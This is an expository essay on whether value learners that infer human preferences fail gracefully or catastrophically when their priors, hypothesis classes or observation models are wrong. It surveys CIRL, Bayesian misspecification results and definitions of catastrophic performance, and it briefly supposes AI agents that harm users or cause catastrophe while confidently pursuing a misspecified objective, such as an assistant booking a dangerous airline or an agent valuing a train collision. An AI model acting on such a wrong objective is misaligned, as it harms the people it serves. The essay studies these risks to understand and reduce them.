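# Whether value learning under uncertainty fails gracefully or catastrophically when its assumptions are wrong

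## What an uncertain value learner is, and what counts as graceful or catastrophic failure

In value learning, an AI system infers what people want from their behaviour instead of receiving a fixed objective from its programmers. The approach responds to an old difficulty, that people are bad at writing down what they want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) borrows an example from a standard textbook, in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for the act of cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again. A system that is uncertain of its objective and uses its owner's behaviour as evidence has at least a chance of working out that the owner wants a clean floor.

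Designers of such a system have to specify which objectives are possible, how likely each one is at the start, and how a person's choices reflect what they want. They can get any of this wrong, and researchers disagree about how much damage that would do.

### How a value learner works

A value learner begins with a prior, a probability distribution over reward functions. A reward function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. The reward functions with nonzero probability make up the learner's hypothesis class. For example, the designers of a travel-booking assistant might assume that travellers care only about price and duration. Its hypothesis class would then contain many ways of trading money against time, but none that accounts for safety, which its user also cares about.

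The learner needs an observation model as well, an assumption about how values produce choices. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, in which better options are exponentially more likely. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the probability that a person with reward function *r* picks option *c\** from a set *C* in this way (here for the simple case where each option leads to one known outcome):

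$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c^*))}{\sum_{c \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c))}$$

The parameter β stands for how rational the person is. At zero the person chooses at random, and as β grows the best option takes nearly all the probability. Bayes' rule then turns each observed choice into a new belief, by multiplying the old probability of every reward function by the probability that it gave to the choice:

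$$P(r \mid c^*) \propto P(c^* \mid r, C)\, P(r)$$

Suppose the travel assistant considers only two reward functions, one for a thrifty traveller and one for a hurried traveller, and gives each a probability of 0.5. The user can take a cheap, slow night bus or an expensive, fast train. The thrifty function gives the bus 2 and the train 1, and the hurried function gives the bus 1 and the train 2. With β at 1, a hurried traveller takes the train with probability 0.73 and a thrifty one with probability 0.27. Seeing the user take the train once raises the assistant's probability for "hurried" from 0.5 to 0.73, and seeing it five times in a row raises it above 0.99.

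Jeon and colleagues show that the same method applies to much more than explicit choices. For example, a person who pushes a robot's arm aside has chosen one correction among many possible ones. When someone switches the robot off instead of leaving it running, the robot can infer that whatever it was about to do had a low reward.

Finally, the learner picks the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over all the reward functions it still considers possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the user, where θ is an unknown number between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The mixed batch is worth 50 whatever θ is, while 90 paperclips are worth 90 times θ. So the robot makes only paperclips if its average estimate of θ is above 5/9, only staples if the estimate is below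 4/9, and 50 of each in between. This caution comes from the averaging, not from an explicit rule, and it disappears once the estimate moves far enough to one side.

Much of the theory places this learner inside an assistance game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the game under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, after inverse reinforcement learning, the older technique of inferring a reward function from behaviour that the technique takes to be optimal or nearly so. Formally the game is a tuple

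$$\langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

where *S* is the set of world states, *A^H* and *A^R* are the actions open to the human and the robot, and *T* gives the probability of the next state once both have acted. Θ is the set of possible reward parameters, *R* the reward function that depends on them, *P₀* the starting distribution over states and parameters, and γ a discount on later rewards. The human observes the true θ and the robot does not. Both receive the same reward, the human's. Two consequences follow. The human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, though no one wrote either goal into the game. And there is always an optimal pair of strategies that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, so nothing else in the history matters.

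That last result shows how much depends on the belief. In the formal game, θ is drawn from the prior *P₀*, which both players know, so the prior is correct by construction. A real assistant has whatever prior its designers gave it. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which scaled the method up to a building game with more than 10^400 possible goals, stresses that the method also needs an accurate model of how humans behave. It counts this among the main reasons why few people had used assistance games in complex settings.

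### A bad prior, a missing hypothesis, a wrong observation model

Misspecification is an error in these assumptions that updating on evidence does not reliably remove. The error can be in the prior, the hypothesis class or the observation model, and the travel assistant can have any one of these errors without the others.

Evidence can still correct a bad prior. Suppose the designers included safety-minded travellers but gave them a probability of one in a million. If a safety-minded traveller is about 2.7 times as likely as any other to make each booking, fourteen bookings bring the odds to roughly even. Someone who travels twice a year would get bad advice for seven years, but the error would shrink over that time.

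It may not shrink in time, though. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, where only the person knows which. At the decisive point, the person can place a block at the side, which suits both shapes, or on top, which suits only the wrong one. The robot assumes the person chooses moves as if building alone, so it counts a side block as twice as likely under the right shape, where it is the only good move, as under the wrong shape, where it is one of two. A starting belief *b* in the right shape therefore rises to 2*b*/(1 + *b*) and no further. From 0.3 it rises to 0.46, and the robot finishes the wrong shape. If the robot begins with more than two thirds of its belief on the wrong shape, no move by the person can prevent the mistake. The robot's assumption about how people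 choose moves contributes to the mistake along with the prior, since a robot that expects people to choose moves as signals can exceed this limit with the same prior.

A missing hypothesis causes a different kind of problem, because no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero. The assistant that considers only price and duration has this problem. Its user took the train five times because the night bus runs on mountain roads, and the assistant concluded that she is in a hurry. As long as the fast connections are also the safe ones, it books what she would have booked. But if a small airline with a poor accident record offers a flight that is cheaper and faster than the train, every reward function in the class ranks that flight first. The assistant may be quite unsure how its user weighs money against time, but that uncertainty gives it no reason to ask her, because no answer would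 change the booking.

Statisticians call the assumption that the truth is one of the hypotheses realizability. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) points out that ordinary methods for tracking uncertainty rely on this assumption, because they estimate which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is. In the paper's proposed method, the robot measures how well its best hypothesis explains what the person does, and gives the person's input less weight when the fit is poor. This would help with a traveller whose choices look like nothing in the class, but not with the five train journeys, because the hurried traveller hypothesis fits them very well.

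A learner with a wrong observation model can misread the evidence and draw the wrong conclusion, even if the true reward function is in its class and has a sensible prior. Suppose the assistant does consider safety, but its user books through an employer's portal that lists only the cheap airline. If the assistant assumes that she saw the whole market, it treats each booking as evidence that she does not mind the risk, so more data makes the error worse. Jeon and colleagues warn of this hazard whenever the learner has to guess what the alternatives were.

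Steinhardt and Evans give further cases in an essay on inverse reinforcement learning. Someone walks to a café that has already closed, and a learner that assumes she knew it was closed concludes that she wanted a walk. In their worked example, Alice has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a model that treats her as rational apart from random noise assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she writes it, the model returns to roughly its starting estimate and attributes the whole episode to noise. A model that allows for procrastination never assigns a high probability to that false conclusion, given the same observations.

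Errors of this kind are normal. Skalse and Abate observe in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that common observation models, including Boltzmann rationality, are all much simpler than the true relation between human preferences and behaviour, and so are misspecified. For example, Boltzmann's formula does not describe a person who is still finding out what she likes, so *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) has to add a separate assumption that the person's own estimates approach the truth over time. In the simulations of *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), an assistant that ignored its human's learning could leave that human worse off than with no assistant.

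### From regret to a measure of catastrophe

Theorists usually measure regret rather than comparing the outcome with having no assistant. Regret is the true value lost by following the chosen policy instead of the best available one. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses "assistance regret", the gap between what the human and assistant achieve together and what the best joint policies would have achieved in hindsight. Regret is a natural measure for a learning algorithm, but it doesn't account for what the human would have had without the assistant.

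An assistant can have the same regret for two users while helping one and harming the other. Suppose a perfect assistant would produce trips worth 100 for each of two travellers, and the actual assistant has a regret of 30, so both get trips worth 70. The first traveller is bad at booking and would have managed 60 alone, so she gains 10. The second is an expert who would have managed 95, so she loses 25, and perhaps her trust in the assistant.

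Measuring upward from the worst possible outcome does not solve the problem either. A capable and malicious agent would bring about that outcome, but Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that the field's central worry is not malice but an agent that does damage as a by-product of pursuing something else, much as people who cut down a rainforest harm its animals without wanting to.

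Their own definition uses two other reference points. Baseline value, written *V*^∅, is the expected true value if no agent is deployed and events run on as they would have. Below it, the agent has done harm. Harm alone is too weak a criterion, though, since a robot that knocks over a vase also lands below baseline. So they add orthogonal value, *V*^⊥, the expected true value of a course of events that has no relation to what people want. In formal terms it is a random trajectory that is statistically independent of the true reward function and has the shortest description as a computer program. For any η between 0 and 1, performance *V* is then η-catastrophic if

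$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1 - \eta) V^{\varnothing}$$

The definition makes sense only where baseline value is higher than orthogonal value. At η = 0 performance is no better than having no agent, and at η = 1 it has fallen all the way to orthogonal value. If trips unrelated to her wishes would be worth 45 to the expert traveller, her loss of 25 is half the distance from 95 to 45, so her assistant is 0.5-catastrophic. The hopeless traveller's assistant is not catastrophic to any degree.

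Marklund and colleagues calculate both reference points for a toy world, a 48-by-48 grid with one randomly placed spot to seek and another to avoid. Orthogonal value there is zero. Baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good position people have already reached through past effort and 3.7 from the improvement that further effort would bring. They also give the example of a city that a player has built over a long time in the computer game Minecraft. An arbitrary arrangement of blocks contains no city, so falling to orthogonal value means losing everything the player made. Catastrophe in this sense means losing what people have achieved. That outcome is still far better than the worst case, which would be a city designed to horrify that particular player. They suggest one in which every structure resembles a giant spider.

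The definition has some weaknesses. The argument that simple, unrelated trajectories are always terrible is informal, and what counts as simple depends on the programming language, as its inventors acknowledge. Performance is also averaged over everything the designer is unsure about, so a design process that leads to orthogonal value one time in a thousand and to baseline value otherwise counts as only 0.001-catastrophic. Few people would find that risk reassuringly small if a civilisation were at stake.

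For value learners, it works particularly well to take the average over the designer's uncertainty, or a third party's, rather than over the agent's own prior, because that prior is one of the assumptions being tested. Judged by its own prior, the travel assistant loses nothing when it books the dangerous airline.

Other researchers use "catastrophic" differently. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study language models trained on a learned reward that contains errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the true goal when a system optimises the proxy. They call the result catastrophic when the proxy reward grows without limit while true utility is no higher than it was before this training. A catastrophic result in this sense need not leave anyone worse off than at the start.

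*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) goes to the other extreme and calls an objective "catastrophic", without qualification, only if it drives human value to its minimum as optimising power grows. It also uses the term "η-catastrophic", but here η is a level of value that the outcome will not exceed in the limit, so a smaller η is worse, whereas for Marklund and colleagues a larger η is worse. If η is set just under the best attainable value, an objective could be η-catastrophic and still lead to an outcome much better than baseline.

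Judging whether a failure is graceful or catastrophic also requires comparing the size of the loss with the size of the error, since any system with sufficiently wrong values can do terrible things. Failure is graceful if a small misspecification causes only small true losses and the outcome stays near baseline value or above it. It is catastrophic if a small misspecification leads to an outcome far below baseline. There is no agreed measure of a small misspecification. For example, leaving out safety could be counted as omitting one of three considerations, as a fault that shows up in one booking out of fifty, or as the only thing about the assistant that matters.

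### The two rival answers

On the graceful view, a learner's uncertainty limits the harm its wrong assumptions can do. A learner that considers several reward functions possible will hedge between them, ask questions when the answers would change its plans, and treat a correction as information about the goal. It may even have a reason to let its user switch it off. When an assistant developed by Laidlaw and colleagues built the walls of a house too tall, the user broke a single block, and the assistant inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks. The learner's assumptions may not need to be exact. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a robot which treats human actions as signals gives people more control over the outcome even if its model of them is inaccurate. A flawed objective can also still produce good results. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors in a learned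 reward are independent of true utility and extreme errors are rare enough, true utility can keep rising as a system optimises that reward harder. On this view, an assistant with roughly the right values is roughly as good as one with exactly the right values, and it improves with use.

On the catastrophic view, uncertainty protects people only while it lasts, and a learner with wrong assumptions can become confident of something false even though its predictions are almost always right. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on the hundredth. A learner that concludes she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly 99 per cent of the time. Strong optimisation then leads the learner to the situations where it is wrong. Cross and colleagues describe an agent that controls two railway switches. It agrees with its human operators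 about three of the four possible settings but gives its highest value to the fourth, in which the trains collide. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) warns more generally that even slightly misspecified rewards can make an assistant directly harmful. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy attribute the danger to competence. Under their conditions, an agent that acts at random is safe because it lacks the skill to do much harm, while a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes tends towards catastrophe unless its designers supplied an impractically large amount of information about what they wanted. They add that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount would avert the catastrophe and still produce something of value.

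## Statistical theory: what a Bayesian learner believes when every hypothesis is false

The catastrophic view depends on the learner becoming confident of something false. In the 1960s, statisticians began to answer mathematically whether Bayesian updating tends to produce such confidence. Their results apply to any Bayesian learner that has given the truth a probability of zero.

### Where the belief ends up

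Suppose the travel assistant watches a user who takes the faster of two flights 60 per cent of the time. The assistant considers only two hypotheses, both false. In one, the user is a hurried traveller who picks the faster flight 70 per cent of the time. In the other, she is a thrifty traveller who picks it 40 per cent of the time. Each time she takes the faster flight, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of "hurried" by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. Each time she takes the slower one, it multiplies them by 0.3/0.6, or 0.5.

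The long-run result depends on how badly each hypothesis predicts, and the standard measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Here *p(x)* is the true probability of an observation *x* and *q(x)* the probability that the hypothesis gives it. The divergence is zero when the two agree everywhere and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For the two hypotheses about the traveller it comes to

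$$D_{70} = 0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023, \qquad D_{40} = 0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx 0.081$$

The gap between them, a little under 0.059 nats, is the average amount that each choice adds to the log odds. If the assistant starts from even odds, the expected log odds after 100 choices are about 5.9, which corresponds to odds of roughly 350 to 1 in favor of a hypothesis that is also false. After 200 choices, they correspond to about 120,000 to 1.

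The odds depend only on the gap between the two divergences. Two hypotheses that both predicted terribly, with divergences of 2.023 and 2.081, would produce the same odds. A probability close to one therefore means only that the other hypotheses predict worse than the favourite, which may itself predict badly. This is why the robot method described earlier has to check separately how well its best hypothesis fits.

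After a hundred choices, the assistant may also favour "thrifty" through bad luck. This happens if the user has taken the faster flight 55 times or fewer, which has a probability of about 18 per cent. After 1,000 choices, the chance that the assistant favours "thrifty" is well under one per cent.

An assistant that kept two thirds of its belief on "hurried" and one third on "thrifty" would give the faster flight a 60 per cent chance, which is exactly right. But Bayes' rule assumes that one of the hypotheses is true and treats every choice as evidence about which one. As the assistant updates, it therefore abandons the correct mixture and becomes nearly certain of a single hypothesis that predicts the wrong probability.

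Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior (the learner's belief after seeing the data) eventually puts all its weight on a limited set of hypotheses. With independent observations, these are the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the result to classes of hypotheses that no finite list of numbers can describe. Their theorem mainly requires that the prior put enough probability near the best-fitting false hypothesis and that the class not be too complex. They found it unsurprising that the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth, since these give the data the highest probability, but how fast it does so was harder to establish.

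*On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the posterior fails to concentrate on the best-fitting hypothesis even though the prior puts some probability on every neighbourhood of it. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) does not need the usual smoothness assumptions when the log-likelihood is a concave function of the unknown quantities and the prior has a similar shape. The standard value learner meets the requirement on the likelihood if β is fixed and the reward is a weighted sum of features such as price and duration, because the Boltzmann formula then gives a log-likelihood that is concave in the weights. So if a user's choices are independent of one another and her habits don't change, such an assistant can be expected to settle on the best-fitting weights even when no weights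 are correct.

### How certain it becomes, and what happens on ties

A Bayesian learner can report a 95 per cent credible interval, a range to which it gives a probability of 95 per cent. When the model is correct, a classical result called the Bernstein–von Mises theorem guarantees that, with plenty of data, intervals of this kind contain the true value about 95 per cent of the time. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, worked out what remains of the guarantee when the model is wrong. The posterior still approaches a bell curve, and the curve still sits in the right place for estimating the best-fitting value. Its width is wrong, however. For a single unknown quantity and *n* observations, the two variances are approximately

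$$\text{variance the learner reports} \approx \frac{1}{nV}, \qquad \text{actual variance of its estimate} \approx \frac{S}{nV^2}$$

where *V* is the curvature of the divergence at its lowest point and *S* is the variance of the slope of the log-likelihood there. In a correct model *S* equals *V*, so the two expressions agree. In a wrong model they can differ by any factor.

Kleijn and van der Vaart illustrate this with a learner that assumes its measurements scatter around an unknown average with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose an assistant makes this assumption about a traveller's hotel ratings, whose standard deviation is really 5. After 100 ratings, its 95 per cent interval extends about 0.2 either side of its estimate of her average, when it should extend nearly 1. Such intervals contain the true average only about 30 per cent of the time. If the ratings instead scatter less than the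 assistant assumes, its intervals are too wide and it is more cautious than it needs to be.

In the hotel example the best-fitting value is also the true one, so more ratings still bring the assistant closer to it. The assistant that chooses between 70 and 40 per cent instead grows more certain of a wrong number.

Two hypotheses can also fit equally well, in which case the learner may never settle on either. Berk gives an example in which the posterior does not converge. In a simple case, a traveller takes the faster flight exactly half the time, and an assistant watching the traveller considers only 60 and 40 per cent. Each choice moves the log odds up or down by about 0.41 with equal probability, so they follow a random walk, which tends to drift further and further from its starting point. After 10,000 choices, there is a better than 90 per cent chance that the assistant is more than 99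 per cent sure of one hypothesis or the other. It will later become equally sure of the other one, and will keep switching forever, at longer and longer intervals. Exact ties are rare, but near ties behave in the same way for a long time.

### When small errors stay small

The same theorem partly supports the graceful view. If the assistant's hypothesis class also included a traveller who takes the faster flight 58 per cent of the time, the assistant would converge on that hypothesis, which diverges from the truth by less than 0.001 nats, and would predict the traveller's choices almost correctly. In *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020) use Berk's result to show more generally that a single learner ends up with approximately correct beliefs if it receives a stream of signals from outside and only slightly misjudges how they depend on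 the state of the world.

Some errors do no lasting damage. Kleijn and van der Vaart prove that a learner trying to recover a curve from noisy measurements can find the right one even if it wrongly assumes that the noise follows a bell curve.

A similar error can do a lot of harm, though. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) reports simulations in which a learner assumed that the noise was equally strong for every data point when it was in fact stronger for some than for others. The learner could choose among regression models of different sizes. As the sample grew, the learner got worse, putting its belief on models with more and more variables. The standard consistency theorems do not rule this out because their conditions do not hold for this model.

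Their remedy is to learn more slowly. The learner raises the likelihood to a power λ, called the learning rate, before it applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(r \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\text{data} \mid r)^{\lambda}\, P(r)$$

When the learning rate λ is 1, the learner updates in the ordinary Bayesian way. A smaller λ gives each observation less weight. The SafeBayes method estimates a suitable λ from the data and tends to choose a small one when ordinary updating fails to converge. Its developers describe the results on their own data as quite encouraging.

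A lower learning rate would help the travel assistant much less. With λ at 0.1, the expected odds after 100 choices are about 1.8 to 1 instead of 350 to 1, so the assistant hedges for longer, but the odds reach 350 to 1 after 1,000 choices. Slower learning delays false certainty here without changing which hypothesis the assistant comes to favor, and it delays the correction of a bad prior.

### Learning from people who learn from each other

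Economists have studied misspecified learning by individuals and by groups, and for groups they have reached apparently opposite conclusions. *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models* (Bohren and Hauser, 2021) considers people trying to learn which of two states of the world is true. They act one after another, and each sees a private signal and the choices of those who went before. They may be wrong about how reliable the signals are, what other people want or how other people reason. The paper proves that if everyone's model is close enough to correct, everyone learns the truth with probability one. It also proves that, except in knife-edge cases, models with similar errors lead to the same set of long-run outcomes.

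Larger errors can make people certain of the wrong state, keep their beliefs cycling, or leave two groups permanently certain of different states after watching the same events. The effect of a bias can depend on where the information comes from. In one of Bohren and Hauser's applications, people who overreact to evidence still learn the truth when they observe signals directly, but their beliefs can cycle when they learn from one another.

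Frick and colleagues prove almost the reverse for a different setting. Members of a large population each receive one private signal at the start, then repeatedly meet others at random and observe their choices, which depend on tastes as well as beliefs. If people are even slightly wrong about how tastes vary in the population, everyone can become certain of the same state, whatever the true state is. For any given state, there are arbitrarily small misperceptions that make everyone certain of it.

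To see how this can happen, consider a simplified example. A new product has an unknown flaw rate, and whenever people believe the rate is *x*, a share *x* of them refuse to buy. But they slightly misjudge each other's tastes and expect the share of refusals to be *x* + 0.01(*x* − 0.3). If the flaw rate is 0.6 and everyone has worked this out from the private signals, they expect 60.3 per cent of people to refuse but see only 60 per cent. They conclude that the flaw rate must be a little lower, about 0.597. Now 59.7 per cent refuse, which is again slightly less than they expected, so the belief keeps falling until it reaches 0.3, where expectation and observation agree. If the true flaw rate is 0.1, the belief rises to 0.3 in the same way. Yet for believed flaw rates between 0.1 and 0.9, nobody's estimate of refusals is off by more than 0.6 of a percentage point.

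Frick and colleagues call this kind of updating "decoupled" from the truth. The private signals came from the product, but all later evidence comes from other people's behaviour, which reflects the product only through their beliefs. A lone learner that keeps receiving outside signals does not have this problem, because the new evidence can correct its errors.

The number of possible states matters too. If people in the example considered only flaw rates of 0.1, 0.2 and so on, refusals of 60 per cent would still fit 0.6 best, and the belief would not move. Frick and colleagues show that with finitely many states, learning succeeds if the misperception is below some threshold, but this threshold falls to zero as the states become more finely divided. This is a problem for designers of value learners, who have good reason to want a rich hypothesis class so that it includes the truth.

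The two results are compatible. Bohren and Hauser assume that there are two states and that, whatever people currently believe, some action is more common in each state than in the other. They point out that fragility appears in settings with infinitely many states and private actions, or where actions can stop being informative in this way. An assistant that observes one person making her own choices is closer to the robust case. An assistant that learns from millions of users who have been following its recommendations may be closer to the fragile case, because their behaviour partly reflects what the assistant already believed.

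*Misspecified Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that one simple rule covers all cases. If the set of possible states is finite or otherwise bounded, and the prior gives weight to all of them, almost any posterior is consistent with Bayes' rule under some wrong model of the signals. So even if we know that a learner follows Bayes' rule, we can rule out almost none of the beliefs it might reach.

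### Brittleness

*Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) gives a more extreme negative result. It begins with an example where small errors in the assumptions barely change the answer. A bag holds 102 coins, one of which always lands heads while the rest are fair. Someone draws a coin and tosses ten heads in a row, so the probability that it is the one that always lands heads is about 0.91. If she had miscounted the coins as 100, and the "fair" coins were slightly unbalanced, her answer would still be about right.

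With measurements on a continuous scale, the answer can change completely. Owhadi and colleagues compare two models for estimating the average of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1 from a single observation at 0.5. In both, a parameter θ shifts probability from one end of the range to the other. The second model differs only in a very narrow gap around 0.5, where the probability density is about a billionth of its value in the first model unless θ is at least 0.999. The first model gives an estimated average of one half. Because the observation falls inside the gap, only the extreme values of θ can plausibly account for it under the second model, so the estimate jumps to nearly 1. A third model, built the same way, would give an estimate of nearly 0.

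These models are almost identical by one standard measure, total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to the same event, and a narrow enough gap hardly affects it. An obvious objection is that this measure can count two models as close even if one makes what actually happened a billion times less likely. Putting the gap in exactly the right place also requires knowing the observation in advance.

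Owhadi and colleagues answer that the worst case in a sensitivity analysis always depends on the data, and that any limit on that dependence would be arbitrary. They also try excluding models that make the data very improbable. In their example, the learner estimates the probability that a measurement exceeds 0.75, and before any data the highest estimate the allowed priors permit is 0.5. They then require every model to give the data a probability within a factor α of a reference value. At α = 1, all models explain the data equally well, so the learner learns nothing and the highest estimate stays at 0.5. It rises to 0.8 at α = 2 and to about 0.99 at α = 10. They conclude that learning and robustness work against each other.

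This is a fair reply if the question is about the worst case, but a designer's mistakes do not usually come from an opponent who has already seen the data. If observations are spread evenly over the range, a gap fixed in advance that covers a millionth of the range would catch about one observation in a million. The paper also notes that Bayesian methods are robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite. Its result is therefore more of a worry for a robot that learns from continuous arm movements than for an assistant that learns from choices between two flights.

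### Learners that choose their own observations

The discussion so far assumes that the learner's actions don't affect the data it receives. But a value learner that acts on its beliefs partly determines what it observes next, and this can keep it from seeing evidence against a false belief.

Suppose the travel assistant learns from ratings out of ten and again considers two hypotheses. A hurried user would rate flights 8 on average and buses 3, while a thrifty one would rate flights 4 and buses 7. The real user enjoys the view from the bus and rates buses 9 and flights 7. If the assistant starts out leaning towards "hurried", it books a flight and gets a rating of around 7, which is one point below the average for a hurried user and three points above the average for a thrifty one. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2, each flight adds about 1 nat of evidence for "hurried"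 over "thrifty". After ten flights, the odds in favour of "hurried" have grown by a factor of more than 20,000, so the assistant keeps booking flights.

The user would rate a bus trip 9 on average, six points higher than the assistant expects from a hurried user. One trip with that rating would provide about 4 nats of evidence against the user being hurried, enough to offset four flights. But the more flights the assistant books, the more confident it becomes that the user is hurried, and the less reason it has to try a bus. The user loses two points on every trip, and the assistant cannot detect this loss from the data it collects. Economists call this kind of resting point a Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which the learner does what is best given its belief, and its belief is the best fit to the data that its actions produce.

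With different ratings, the same assistant would keep switching between flights and buses. Suppose the user really rates flights 5 and buses 4. Her rating of flights makes her look thrifty, so the assistant eventually books buses instead. Her rating of buses then makes her look hurried, so it eventually returns to flights.

Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017), in *Active learning with a misspecified prior*, analyse this type of problem in general. Their agent assigns zero probability to the truth, repeatedly chooses an action, and observes a noisy payoff that depends on the action. For an agent with two hypotheses, they work out all the possible long-run beliefs and actions. In one example with three actions, the beliefs of an agent that cares only about its immediate payoff converge, while those of a sufficiently patient agent do not. The patient agent values information more, so it is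 willing to accept lower immediate payoffs to get it. Exploration can thus keep a learner from settling on a false belief, but it cannot lead the learner to a true hypothesis when every hypothesis is false.

### What the best-fitting value is worth

*Competing Models* (Montiel Olea, Ortoleva and colleagues, 2019) shows that whether competing learners' confidence reveals which of them to trust depends on how much data they have. In its example, Dr. A believes that only one variable matters for a forecast, while Dr. B considers a hundred, all of which matter. They begin equally confident and then see five data points. Dr. A has only one coefficient to estimate, while Dr. B has barely started estimating a hundred. Dr. A is therefore more confident at this stage, even though her model leaves out 99 relevant variables.

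As data accumulate, Dr. A must attribute everything she ignores to noise, and her confidence falls behind that of her rivals. With large samples, a model that omits a relevant variable is never the most confident. The small-sample result requires extra assumptions about the priors. Still, a personal assistant often has only a few observations of a new user, and at that stage an assistant that ignores safety might well be more confident in its recommendations than one that considers it.

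Even with unlimited data, the best-fitting value under a false model may not be the right one to act on. In *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026) ask when a sensible Bayesian would act on it. To set aside sampling error, they assume that the decision-maker knows the distribution of the data perfectly and is uncertain only about how wrong the model is.

They find that the decision-maker becomes certain of the best-fitting value if she assumes in advance that the model's errors are negligible and that much larger errors are extremely unlikely. She keeps this assumption even when the data plainly contradict the model. But if she gives any fixed probability, however small, to a broader range of possible errors, then once the data contradict the model she stops being certain and falls back on that broader range. Assuming heavy-tailed errors has a similar effect.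 A value learner that allowed for serious errors in its observation model would therefore remain somewhat uncertain about what its user wants, even with endless data.

Andrews and colleagues also propose an interval that widens as the model fits worse. In the simplest case it is the *t*-interval from introductory statistics, applied to conflicting estimates instead of noisy observations. Suppose an assistant has unlimited data showing that a user will pay 20 euros to save an hour when she books trains, 24 for buses, 28 for flights and 40 for taxis. A learner that assumes a single true figure and weights the four kinds of booking equally becomes certain of the average, 28 euros. Andrews and colleagues' 95 per cent interval runs from about 14 to 42. If the four figures had been 27, 28, 28 and 29, it would run only from about 27 to 29.

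The interval depends on how much the sources disagree and on the assumption that their errors average to zero. If all four figures came from an employer's booking portal that hid the more expensive options, they could agree closely and all be too low. The interval would then be narrow and too low. With only one source, there would be no disagreement to measure, so the method could not produce an interval.

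A hypothesis that predicts very well may still be badly wrong about what people value. Suppose a dangerous airline comes up in one booking out of fifty, and the user refuses it 90 per cent of the time. One hypothesis ignores safety, so it gives the right probabilities for the other 49 bookings but predicts that she will accept the dangerous airline 90 per cent of the time. A second hypothesis is exactly right about the dangerous airline but predicts that she will take the faster flight in 75 per cent of ordinary bookings, when the true figure is 60. Averaged over all bookings, the first has a divergence of about 0.035 nats and the second about 0.053. If these are the only two hypotheses, a learner with enough data becomes certain of the one that ignores safety, because the divergence weights each error by how often it comes up and not by how much harm would come from acting on it.

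## Theory of reward inference: how errors in the model of the human change the inferred values

A learner that predicted every choice correctly could still be wrong about what its user wants, because very different values can lead to the same choices. A wrong observation model adds further errors.

### Why behaviour does not determine values

Suppose a traveller always takes the train. She may like trains and choose well. She may hate trains but choose so badly that she takes one every time. Or she may not care how she travels and take the train out of habit.

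*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes a person as a pair: a reward function *R* and a planner *p* that turns *R* into behaviour. A learner observes only the resulting policy π, which gives the person's action in every situation. Many different pairs produce the same policy, so watching the person for longer cannot show which pair is correct.

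When several theories fit the data, scientists usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this does not work here. They measure the complexity *K* of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward function gives the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself:

$$K(p, R) \ge K(\pi) - c$$

Here *c* is a constant that does not depend on the person. Some absurd pairs come very close to this minimum, because each needs only a description of the policy and a few more lines of code. One combines a perfectly rational planner with a reward function that gives a point for whatever the person does. Another combines a planner that always picks the worst option with a reward function that takes a point away for whatever she does. A third combines a planner that simply contains the policy with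 a reward function that is zero everywhere.

A sensible account of the traveller is probably longer than her policy alone, because it also separates her goals from her mistakes. A preference for simplicity therefore gives the learner no reason to choose that account, and no way to determine even whether she loves trains or hates them.

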